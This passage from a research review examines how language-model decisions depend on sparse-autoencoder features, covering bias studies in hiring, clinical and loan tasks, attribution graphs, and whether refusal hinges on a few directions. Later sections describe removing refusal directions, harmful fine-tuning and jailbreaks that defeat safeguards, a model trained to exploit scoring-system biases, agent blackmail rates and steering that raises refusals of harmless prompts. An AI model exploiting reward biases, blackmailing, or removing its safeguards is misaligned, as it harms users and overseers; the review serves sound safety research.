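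Gemma may need fewer than 500 dimensions to represent race, because the 500-dimensional subspace can include a lot of unrelated information. Removing the whole subspace made Gemma reject every job applicant, but so did removing a random subspace of the same size. The two studies disagree more clearly about whether a representation of race carries over from one prompt to another. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the final token, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

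### Small biases near the threshold

A feature can influence every decision without changing many outcomes. Suppose a model accepts an applicant when its "yes" logit minus its "no" logit is above zero. The table compares a feature that adds 0.3 to this difference for everyone with a certain trait and a feature that adds 5.

| Logit difference without the feature | With a feature that adds 0.3 | With a feature that adds 5 |
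|---|---|---|
| −4.0 (rejected) | −3.7 (rejected) | 1.0 (accepted) |
| −0.2 (rejected) | 0.1 (accepted) | 4.8 (accepted) |
| 0.1 (accepted) | 0.4 (accepted) | 5.1 (accepted) |
| 2.5 (accepted) | 2.8 (accepted) | 7.5 (accepted) |

The smaller feature changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise fall short by less than 0.3. If the other features' contributions have a total size of 9.7, the smaller feature's share of the decision is 3%.

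Now suppose that 100,000 applicants have the trait, and that without the feature their logit differences would follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3. The smaller feature turns about 4,000 rejections into acceptances, and the larger one about 45,000. If the model would otherwise accept only 10% of these applicants, the smaller feature changes fewer decisions, about 1,900. But it raises acceptances by 19%, from 10,000 to 11,900, compared with 8% when the model would otherwise accept half. An audit of 100 of these applicants would include only two to four decisions changed by the smaller feature, so it could easily miss the bias.

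*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports even smaller biases. In the study, 29 models chose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations, using résumés that stated each person's gender, race and disability status. In models trained to follow instructions, being a woman added 0.119 to the log-odds of selection and being Black added 0.079, while having a disability subtracted 0.066. For two otherwise equal candidates, 0.119 raises the woman's chance from 50% to about 53%. An extra year of education had about the same effect, so ordinary differences in qualifications can easily outweigh these traits.

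All 20 instruction-trained models favored women, and 18 favored Black candidates. For disability, the direction of the bias varied between models.

Wang and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold. It also made every qualification count three to five times as much, because the original models hardly responded to the résumés. Much of the increase in bias may therefore come from a general increase in sensitivity to résumé content. These behavioral measurements show how much a trait influences decisions, but not how many learned features are behind that influence.

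Distance from the threshold might also help explain why company descriptions exposed bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. The added text may have moved more candidates close to the threshold, where an existing preference could change the answer, or it may have strengthened that preference. Interview rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but measuring logit differences for matched résumés could.

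### Race features in clinical models

Models can change their medical answers when a prompt mentions a patient's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test in which adding demographic descriptions changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. Adding any extra words might have changed some of those answers, so the figure does not measure a consistent bias for or against a group.

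In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features that might cause such a bias. They ran hospital discharge summaries through Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then trained a probe to predict from the models' SAE features whether each patient was Black or White. The most predictive feature in each model responded to mentions of African Americans. Only 4.3% of the summaries stated the patient's race, but the 2B model's feature also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and gestational hypertension, a pregnancy complication that is more common among Black patients.

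The usual feature labels were unreliable in medical text. One feature with a label about vehicle repairs often responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model write new descriptions based on clinical notes.

The researchers then asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the feature for Black patients raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with a feature for White patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. The models' reasoning never mentioned race as a factor. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so these figures show only the feature's amplified effect.

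Ablation worked fairly well on a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace prompted the models to generate patients with particular conditions, and most of the generated patients were Black. Removing the feature lowered that share more than adding a warning against stereotypes to the prompt did.

| Condition (model) | Black patients, no intervention | With the warning | With the feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
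| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The gender of invented patients can be just as easy to change. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), researchers copied part of a middle layer's output for the word "male" into the last token of a condition's name. The copied output had no effect at normal strength, but at twice that strength or more, it made every patient male.

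On more realistic tasks, ablating race features had very little effect. The models had to assess from a real hospital note whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions, or decide from a medical scenario whether to give pain medication. When Ahsan and Wallace changed only the patient's stated race, the average logit difference moved by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the model and task. In the pain scenarios, the direction also differed between models, with the smaller one favoring Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one favoring White patients by 0.20.

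Ahsan and Wallace then ablated every feature they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This reduced the racial difference of 0.51 for fibroids by 0.05 and the difference of 0.18 for gestational hypertension by 0.03. It had no effect in the other three tests, and ablating race features in five layers at once did not help. A simple instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

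Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, a model may mix race with clinical concepts and spread it over more features. Race also affects the two tasks differently. A model inventing a patient has to choose a race, so a feature for race directly affects the words it writes. When it judges a real patient's risk, race can affect the answer only through some association with the condition, and other features may represent that association.

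The type of edit may matter as well. Karvonen and Marks moved activations along a direction that captures any average difference between groups, while Ahsan and Wallace removed only features whose descriptions mentioned race or ethnicity. The second edit would leave in place any information about race in other features or in the SAE's reconstruction error, which the first might remove. Testing both edits on the same clinical notes would show how much the type of edit matters.

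### Loans, expertise and court cases

Amplifying a model's race direction can have a large effect on its decisions even if race hardly affects them ordinarily. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name associated with Black applicants and the other a name associated with White applicants. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favor of the White name and 10 in favor of the Black name.

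They then averaged the difference in activations between the paired applications and added multiples of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. Adding 40 times the average difference in layers 18 to 24 changed almost all of the approvals to denials. The average difference was only about 1% as long as a typical activation, so the added vector was about 40% as long. Changing the name in the prompt, which produces the difference at its original size, almost never changed the decision.

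Steering in either direction rarely turned denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a one-sided hidden bias, but the model denied nearly three quarters of applications, so many denied applications may have been further from the threshold than the approved ones. As a control, they steered with the average difference between names associated with the same race, and this changed far fewer decisions. However, that difference was also much smaller, so multiplying it by the same number steered the model less strongly. A random direction of equal length would be a better comparison.

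SAEs with about 16,000 features did not reveal a race feature in any of the four layers examined. The model may represent race with many features, or the SAEs may have been too small to isolate it.

Directions for job-relevant traits can also influence a model's hiring decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built an expertise direction by contrasting statements from experts and beginners. Steering Gemma 2 2B toward expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering away lowered it to 24.8%. In Llama 3 8B, steering away lowered the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Yet without steering, the candidates Llama rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted. They also found that candidates' race and gender affected the models' internal expertise scores, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

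In law, *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) measures the influence of inputs instead of internal features. It tests a model trained on past court cases by changing one fact about a defendant at a time. Changing the number of prior cases shifted the predicted probabilities by 0.0032 on average, and changing age shifted them by 0.0017. Protected demographic traits had the smallest effects. Averages this small could still include some large changes for defendants near a threshold.

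Other work proposes uses for these methods without measuring their effects on decisions. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that would let recruiters compare matched résumés and suppress internal representations linked to bias. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* presents SAEs as a way to make medical models easier to interpret.

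## How common is it for a few features to dominate?

No study has yet measured how often a few features dominate across a representative sample of high-stakes decisions. Most published cases were reported because an intervention worked, so counting them would not show how common dominance is. Studies that test many features or several models are a better guide. In those studies, some features mattered much more than others, but no single feature accounted for most of a decision at its normal strength.

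### Selection bias in published cases

Researchers often search for important features by steering with many candidates and reporting the ones that change the model's behavior. OpenAI's search for misalignment features in GPT-4o, for example, started with 1,000 candidates and ended with ten. This is a sensible way to find useful features, but it provides little evidence of how often a decision depends on such a feature.

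As a hypothetical example, suppose one feature normally carries the decision in 100 out of 1,000 cases. Researchers using strong steering find a feature that changes the outcome in 90 of those cases and in 360 of the other 900. Only 20% of their 450 successful experiments would then involve a decision that one feature normally carries. Someone who read only about the successes could not work out that the true rate across all cases is 10%.

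*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) checked two published features of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. The features come from *Do I Know This Entity?* and distinguish names the model recognizes from names it does not. On 400 questions about unfamiliar names, the original steering method raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. At several tokens, that method adds a vector about twice as long as the activation.

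Che and Li then set the unfamiliar-name feature at one token to a value near the top of its normal range. The model declined only 1.5 percentage points more often, which they could not distinguish from no change. When they set the feature at the same token to the much higher value that steering produces, the model declined 12 points more often.

They also measured how much of the ordinary difference in the model's behavior between familiar and unfamiliar names each feature accounts for. They copied the feature's value from a question about an unfamiliar name into a matched question about a familiar one. Copying the unfamiliar-name feature reproduced 12% of the difference in how often the model declined, and copying the familiar-name feature reproduced 5%, but neither figure was clearly above zero. In the same test, a set of 147 features for subject-verb agreement in a small Pythia model reproduced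 about 95% of the corresponding difference.

The test can detect a concentrated effect. Moving activations along the refusal direction, within the normal range, raised refusals by 29 points.

Any rate would also depend on whether researchers add a signal or remove it. Che and Li computed a difference-in-means direction for unfamiliar names in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the signal reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, adding it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. A survey using only one of these tests would put the two models in opposite categories. The 7% figure for Llama may also understate the direction's role, since later layers can compensate for the removal.

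Selection also affects studies that don't rely on steering. Lindsey and colleagues traced how features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as "undoubtedly a biased sample". A decision that depends on five strong features is easier to explain than one that depends on 500 weak ones, so the successful quarter probably contains a larger share of decisions dominated by a few features than the full set of prompts does.

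### One feature's effects across many contexts

Hoang and colleagues took a more systematic approach in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded how each removal changed the logit of every token in the model's vocabulary:

*Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature*

Each context gives one such vector, and together the vectors form a cloud. To see whether the cloud points in one direction, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between contexts:

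*C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs of different contexts*

*C* is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits the same way, and close to 0 if the pushes are unrelated.

Very few features had one consistent direction. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 features selected for factual questions about cities had enough data to analyze, and only 25 of them had a consistent direction. Three of the 239 features selected for copying, labeling, rule-following and translation tasks also had one. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the factual features had partly predictable effects, with some low-dimensional structure that usually spanned several directions.

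Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activation, but the effect of that change on later layers depends on the context. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text. Removing the feature lowers the logit for "apple" in one prompt and the logit for "car" in another. The cosine between these two logit changes is 0, even though the feature was helping the model copy a word in both prompts.

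This example also shows why the result does not settle how concentrated decisions are. The copying feature could decide the answer in every prompt and still have no consistent direction across the whole vocabulary. A yes-or-no decision depends on only one logit difference, which a feature might affect consistently even if its effects on other words vary. Hoang and colleagues' finding is mainly a reason not to assume that a feature will steer a model the same way everywhere.

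Their joint ablations come closer to measuring concentration. For each task, they removed all the selected features at the last token of prompts the model had answered correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activity, and averaged the results over 20 trials. The table gives some of the results. A ReLU SAE keeps every feature with a positive strength, while a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest ones.

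| Task and type of SAE | Features removed | Accuracy afterward | Accuracy with control features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a random sequence, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copying a random sequence, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels, ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Matching words to labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing invented rules, ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
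| Completing invented rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

Removing nine of 65,000 features was enough to ruin performance on the labeling task, so performance was highly concentrated in a few features. But Hoang and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy fell when they removed each feature alone, so it is unclear whether one of the nine caused most of the drop. The task also looks much less concentrated with the ReLU SAE.

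Hoang and colleagues selected between 4 and 78 features for each of the copying, labeling, rule and translation tasks, and between 2,828 and 12,900 for questions about which country a city is in. Because they selected the two groups in different ways, the gap is not good evidence that models follow rules with a few features and recall facts with thousands.

For the first group, they kept a feature only if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of its prompt families. This rule discards any feature tied to a particular word. For the city questions, they used an optimization method that looks for a small set of features that can change a city's country without changing its language or continent. The set has to cover all the cities in the data. A feature for Japan would help with Tokyo and Osaka but not with Paris, so the 90% rule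 would reject it, while the optimization might keep it.

With the ReLU SAE, 5,185 of the 12,900 factual features had fewer than eight usable contexts, which suggests many of them matter for only a few cities. So the answer about any one city could depend on just a few features. To compare the two kinds of task, researchers would have to apply the same selection rule to both and count the features that matter for each answer.

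### Removing features one at a time

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) tests how removing single features affects Chronos-T5-Large, a model that forecasts series of numbers. Mishra trained SAEs with 8,192 features on several of the model's layers, then removed features one at a time in three of those layers. All 392 removals increased a standard measure of forecast error.

In an early layer and a middle layer, a few features had much larger effects than the rest. The largest increase in error was 27.7 times the median in the early layer and 30.5 times the median in the middle one. In the last encoder layer, the largest increase was only 3.9 times the median in a test of 64 features, and 1.03 times in a test of 200.

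A feature does not necessarily dominate even if its effect is 30 times the median. Mishra's averages for the middle layer imply that the top feature accounted for about 12% of the total effect of the 64 features tested there. The effective number of features was about 23. The ratio can be high because most features have very little effect, while a couple of dozen others still produce most of the total.

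The finding that every ablation did harm is weaker than it looks, because Mishra compared each ablation with the original model. Each measured increase in error therefore includes the damage from replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. In the test of 200 features, the increases were nearly identical, averaging 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Removing those features cumulatively barely changed the error, which was 3.59 with the first removals and 3.58 at the end. Nearly all of the harm in that layer thus seems to come from the reconstruction.

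In the other two layers, the same problem would make the effects look more equal than they are, because it adds a similar amount to each. The true concentration could be higher than 12%. Mishra also chose the features by the size of their learned directions instead of at random, and tested them on one collection of data. The results come from forecasts, not from choices between two actions.

Cho and colleagues' tests of single-word features were far broader, drawing on 3.9 million features from six language models. In most combinations of layer and SAE, removing single-word features did more damage than removing other features with similar activity, but only on average.

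The individual effects were often small. Removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average, which cuts its odds against any given alternative by about 6%. Only 13% of the features for such nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of the features for numbers. In the Gemma-2-2B tests, removing features in late layers did 13 to 30 times as much damage as removing those in early layers. So a feature can be necessary in the statistical sense even if removing it would not change any choice the model makes.

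These results also vary between models with the same type of SAE. With SAEs from the GemmaScope collection, removal had a significant effect in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B but in only 9 of 26 in Gemma-3-1B. After removal, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 62% to 71% of the time in the two Gemma-2 models and 91% of the time in Gemma-3-1B. A figure from one model or one collection of SAEs therefore can't represent language models in general.

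### The same decision in three models

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to three models and found that only one concentrated the decision in a few features. Each prompt described a social situation in a named country, included a false claim about local customs, and asked the model for advice. For example, a prompt might state that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, when the documented custom is to wait. Arif and colleagues counted an answer as resisting the claim if it matched the documented custom.

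They first tested how well a model's activations just before it answered predicted whether it would resist. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Best single feature | Probe on the full activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

In Qwen, the same feature ranked first in every split of the data. It was active on 89% of the answers that resisted the false claim and 37% of those that did not. In Llama and Gemma, no feature came close to the full activation. Some of that difference may come from the SAEs. In those two models, their reconstruction errors were larger than the differences between prompts at almost every layer, so the SAEs could have missed a concentrated signal.

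Qwen's feature hardly affected the answers. In a test of 200 prompts, the model resisted 46.2% of the false claims without any intervention. Switching the feature off while the model wrote its answer left the rate at 46.2%, and switching it on raised the rate to 49.5%. Tripling the strength had no further effect. Switching on a random feature gave a rate of 46.0%. The edits did reach the model's output, since they changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers. By the layers Arif and colleagues tested, the decision seems to depend on many directions, with this feature mostly reflecting the decision rather than causing it.

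The decision was easy to change by other means. Erasing the false claim from Qwen's activations before the middle layers raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%.

Counting attention heads instead of features gives a different ranking of the models. Llama reads the false claim mainly in four middle layers, which have 128 heads. Stopping eight of those heads from reading it raised resistance from 18.0% to 46.5%, almost the same as stopping all 128 (47.0%). In Gemma, stopping eight heads raised resistance from 14.2% to 23.5%, while stopping all the heads in the corresponding layers raised it to 59.0%. Arif and colleagues could not run this test on Qwen because of the model's design. Llama therefore takes in the claim mainly through a few heads, but no single feature predicts its decision well.

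The degree of concentration also depended on which outcome was measured. Gemma's eight heads accounted for 57% of their layers' effect on the relative probability of two prepared answers, but 21% of the effect on the advice the model wrote. A survey based only on probabilities could overstate how concentrated a model's actual decisions are.

### Attribution graphs

Testing features one at a time does not show how they work together. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and how they influenced each other. To draw one, researchers first build a replacement model, in which learned features replace the original model's multi-layer perceptrons. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features.

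The replacement is imperfect, so the graph includes error nodes for whatever the features miss. The attention patterns stay the same as in the original run. Researchers then work back from the output, estimating how much each feature added to the ones after it. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favor "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin".

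The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the nodes and connections that contribute little. This can make a decision look more concentrated than it is. Suppose five features contribute 1.0 each to an answer and another 500 contribute 0.02 each. A graph that leaves out everything below 0.1 shows only the first five, even though the other 500 contributed 10 of the total 15.

Researchers also group related features by hand and draw each group as one box, so a box labeled "Texas" can contain many features. Error nodes have no interpretation. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. The refuse-and-redirect feature in Haiku works by changing attention, so its main effect would not appear in such a graph.

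In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) pruned the graph of a model's computation to find the part that best reproduces its full output. In a variety of models, a small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens. But they counted nodes in the computation rather than SAE features, and other small parts may also be sufficient.

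Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt and call this "the rule, not the exception". In one case, they studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its scoring system, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed only a weak pathway from the features for these biases and several stronger ones from features for ordinary recipes. Yet pushing the bias features below zero changed the answer to "vegetables". That result alone would make a minor contributor look like the main cause.

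### Features near the cutoff

Attribution graphs that use TopK SAEs have a further problem. Li showed that the distance between each feature's score and the cutoff determines much of what these graphs contain.

Suppose an SAE keeps the two features with the highest scores, and three candidates score 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0. A researcher then removes a feature in an earlier layer, which lowers the second score to 1.9 and leaves the others unchanged. The third feature replaces the second, so the second feature's strength falls from 2.1 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 2.0. A standard attribution graph holds the selection of features fixed, so it predicts that the second feature will fall slightly and the third will stay at zero.

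Errors like this were common in the small Pythia models that Li studied. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the standard graph's typical error was 74% of the size of the true change in feature strengths. Li's alternative, the margin graph, reapplies the cutoff after estimating the new scores, and its typical error was 12%. With a ReLU SAE, which does not fix the number of active features, the standard graph's error was only 7.5%.

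The same instability affects comparisons between SAEs. Li trained several that differed only in their random starting weights, then tried to express one SAE's graph in terms of another's features. All of the second SAE's features together reproduced 85% of the graph, but its selected features alone reproduced 47%. Adding back the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss.

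Counting the features in such a graph is therefore a poor way to measure concentration, because a small change in scores can replace several of them. The model's decision may be much more stable than the list of features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, features that newly passed the cutoff accounted for only about 8% of the change in the model's output. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku use a different kind of dictionary, and it is unclear whether they have the same weakness.

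### How to measure a real rate

Researchers could estimate how common concentration is if they chose the decisions before looking for features. They would define a population, such as a model's decisions on requests for medical advice in a given month, and sample from it at random. The sample would have to include easy decisions as well as close ones, because almost any feature can be pivotal when the logit difference is near zero. They would also have to report every sampled decision, including those where no intervention worked.

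For each decision, they would rank the features by attribution and remove the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, recording the logit difference each time. The resulting ablation curve would show whether removing any of these sets reverses the decision and, if so, how small a set is enough. It would also show how much of the original logit difference remains, which is more informative than a count of reversals. Setting the removed features to values from comparable prompts, as Che and Li did, would keep the edits close to the model's normal range.

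Random controls need as many attempts as the real search. Suppose each random feature independently has a 1% chance of reversing a borderline decision. Someone who tests 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Comparing the best of 100 chosen features with one random feature would therefore make almost any borderline decision look concentrated in a few features.

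The researchers would recompute the curves with several dictionaries that differ in type, size and random seed. For each one, they would also run the model on the full reconstruction with no features removed. If that alone changes the decision, the dictionary can't be used to explain it, and the study should report how often this happens. A decision would count as concentrated only if most of the usable dictionaries agreed.

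This is practical for decisions expressed in a single token. Testing one chosen set and 20 random sets at each of seven sizes, in each of five dictionaries, takes 735 runs per decision, or 735,000 runs for 1,000 decisions. If a single feature were pivotal in 10% of those decisions, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. If no single feature were pivotal in any of them, the true rate would very likely be below 0.3%.

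Agents are much harder to survey because their behavior varies from run to run. If removing a feature lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 10%, researchers would need about 140 runs with the feature and 140 without it to detect the change reliably. Repeating all 735 ablations that many times would take about 100,000 runs for a single scenario. A practical study of agents would have to test far fewer sets of features or start runs from saved points just before the harmful action.

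## Does dependence on a few features make a model fragile?

A safeguard that depends on one feature is easier to remove for anyone who can edit the model's internals. It is less clear whether this dependence also helps people who can only send the model text. Developers can train a model to keep refusing even without its main refusal direction, but many of the methods work unevenly or make the model worse at other things.

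### A single point of failure

The argument for fragility has four steps:

1. One feature is pivotal.
2. Something weakens that feature, such as an unusual input, further training, compression or deliberate tampering.
3. Nothing else in the model makes up for the loss.
4. The decision reverses.

The second step happens only if the change is large enough. In the loan example, the pivotal feature contributed 4.0 to a logit difference of 3.0, so its contribution would have to fall by three quarters before the model denied the loan.

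The third step assumes there is no second check, and having several features does not guarantee one. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above zero, and harmful requests score 4 on average. The table shows how often random variation following a bell curve would push a harmful request's score below zero.

| What produces the score | Standard deviation of the score | Chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
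| One feature contributing 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Four features contributing 1 each, varying independently | 1 | 0.003% |
| Four features contributing 1 each, varying together | 2 | 2.3% |

Relying on four features is much safer than relying on one if the features vary independently, but no safer if every disturbance affects them all equally. Backup features have the same limitation, since whatever weakens the main features may weaken their backups too.

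There is slight evidence that Gemma-2-9B-IT has a fallback when refusal is weakened. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), ablating refusal-related features at layer 31 lowered outright refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. The model deflected another 15% of requests, and only 10% of replies neither refused nor deflected. The deflections may come from a separate mechanism, or they may just be weakened refusals.

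### Editing a model and sending it text

People who have a model's weights can bring about the second step directly, as the original refusal experiments did. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that a company hosting a model can filter inputs, monitor use and cut off access. These measures don't stop someone who works on the weights offline.

Further training on harmful material can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, so concentration is only one reason they are easy to remove. Brugere and colleagues trained seven versions of Llama-3.2-1B this way, each with a different defense. After 100 training steps, all seven scored within 0.07 of the undefended model on a harm scale from 0 to 1. Reducing a model's dependence on one direction did not prevent this.

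Someone who can only send text can weaken a feature the model depends on, but cannot remove it. Some prompts suppress the refusal signal while the harm signal stays strong, and a harmful request can produce a weaker refusal signal in one language than in another. To show that depending on one feature makes a model easier to fool, however, researchers would have to compare models that do with similar models that don't.

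*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that dependence on a few features makes a model fragile. Ablating the refusal direction doubled vulnerability to plainly harmful requests in all twelve models tested, so they all depended on such a direction to some extent. But identically trained models fail on different jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. A dependence that all the models share cannot by itself explain why a prompt works on one model and not on another.

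Further training can unintentionally weaken refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts when developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions, and identifies this drift as a main cause of lost safety. Limiting the drift reduced the risk and kept the gains on the intended task. The method also included a warm-up phase and broader training data, so limiting the drift may not explain all of the improvement.

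*RefusalGuard* (2026) considers whether fine-tuning moves the activations for harmful requests away from the region that triggers refusal or changes the region itself. Refusal would also become more brittle if those activations ended up near the region's edge, where a small disturbance could push them out.

Fine-tuning can also change the layer where researchers find the refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes adding the original model's direction at the new layer of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data. Attack success fell from 31 to 4 on one test and from 18.4 to 10.8 on another, but rose from 1.4 to 2.8 on a third. The old direction still had some effect but did not fully restore the safeguard.

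Compressing a model often means storing its weights with less precision. If the rounding errors are spread over many directions, little error should fall along any one of them, so the decisions most at risk would be those already close to the threshold. This reasoning fails if the errors are systematic.

### The critical suppression threshold

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) offers a way to measure how much weakening an image classifier's decision can withstand. Flovik fine-tuned two networks on Imagenette, a set of photos in ten easily distinguished classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which combines local patterns in an image, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which treats small patches as tokens. Flovik then trained an SAE on each network's activations just before the final layer and found the feature most active on each class.

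To suppress a feature, Flovik weakened the final layer's weights wherever the feature's direction was large. If *xⱼ* is the *j*th number in the activation, *wⱼ* is its weight toward the class, *dⱼ* is the *j*th number in the feature's direction and *α* is the strength of suppression, the class score becomes

*score(α) = Σ wⱼxⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|dⱼ|)*

The critical suppression threshold is the value of *α* at which this score reaches zero. Flovik computes it separately for each image and leaves out the constant that the network adds to every score for the class. A low threshold means that the class relies heavily on its dominant feature. For small values of *α* the score falls in a straight line, which gives a quick estimate:

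*threshold ≈ Σ wⱼxⱼ / Σ |dⱼ|wⱼxⱼ*

Here are two invented images with the same initial score:

| Image | Evidence where \|d\| = 0.5 | Evidence where \|d\| = 0.1 | Evidence where d = 0 | Initial score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | −2 | 7 | 3.3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | −2 | 7 | 6.7 |

The network is equally confident about both images, but image B can withstand twice as much suppression because less of its evidence depends on the feature. The quick estimates, 2.1 and 3.3, are both too low because the straight line keeps subtracting evidence that has already reached zero.

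The network usually changes its answer before the score reaches zero. If the runner-up class's score stays at 2, the answer for image A changes at *α* = 1.5. Flovik therefore compared the thresholds with the strength at which accuracy on the class falls to 50%.

In ResNet-18, accuracy on churches held steady as suppression increased and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on the other classes stayed high. Targeting the other classes in turn produced the same pattern, with the drops at different suppression strengths. The computed thresholds were close to the strengths that halved accuracy, and the quick estimate was a reasonable lower bound.

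ViT-B/16 showed similar drops, but the thresholds varied more between classes and the quick estimate was far too low. Accuracy also halved well before the typical image reached its threshold, so the threshold overstates how much suppression the predictions can withstand. Flovik suggests the transformer's scores are less decisive, so a competing class overtakes the correct one sooner.

The suppression curves for ResNet-18 hardly changed across ten SAEs trained from different starting points, even though the SAEs learned different dictionaries. Retraining the classifier changed the curves more. When Flovik used small batches of 8 to 16 images per training update, suppression could bring accuracy close to zero on every class, but with batches of 64 to 128 it could do so on only some classes. Reliance on a dominant feature can therefore depend on how developers train a network, as well as on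 its design and the task.

When one feature is suppressed, others can serve as a second check. Suppressing a feature for tower-like shapes lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped, but had little effect on churches. Flovik attributes the small effect on churches to their other recognizable features, such as steeples and stained glass.

The threshold is an imperfect measure of reliance on one feature because the edit weakens every weight that the feature's direction touches, which also removes evidence from other features that use those weights. The threshold also measures resistance to editing the network, not resistance to unusual images. Flovik suggests that the model may be easier to fool on images with low thresholds but leaves testing this to future work.

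### What strengthening refusal costs

Developers could protect a model by holding its refusal feature at a high value if that feature affected only refusal. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* tested this in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by setting one of 24,576 features to a strength of 10 or 12 throughout each reply. The first two rows of the table use prompts from the Wild Guard benchmark, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

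| Measure | No steering | Strength 10 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering also helped against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, whose average success rate fell from 55.9% to 32.6% at the higher strength.

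The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower accuracy. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the steered model chose C far more often than any other option. Strengthening a feature for Western philosophy could cause even larger losses, so the damage seems to come from strong steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful prompts rising from 59.8% to 80.0% and MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

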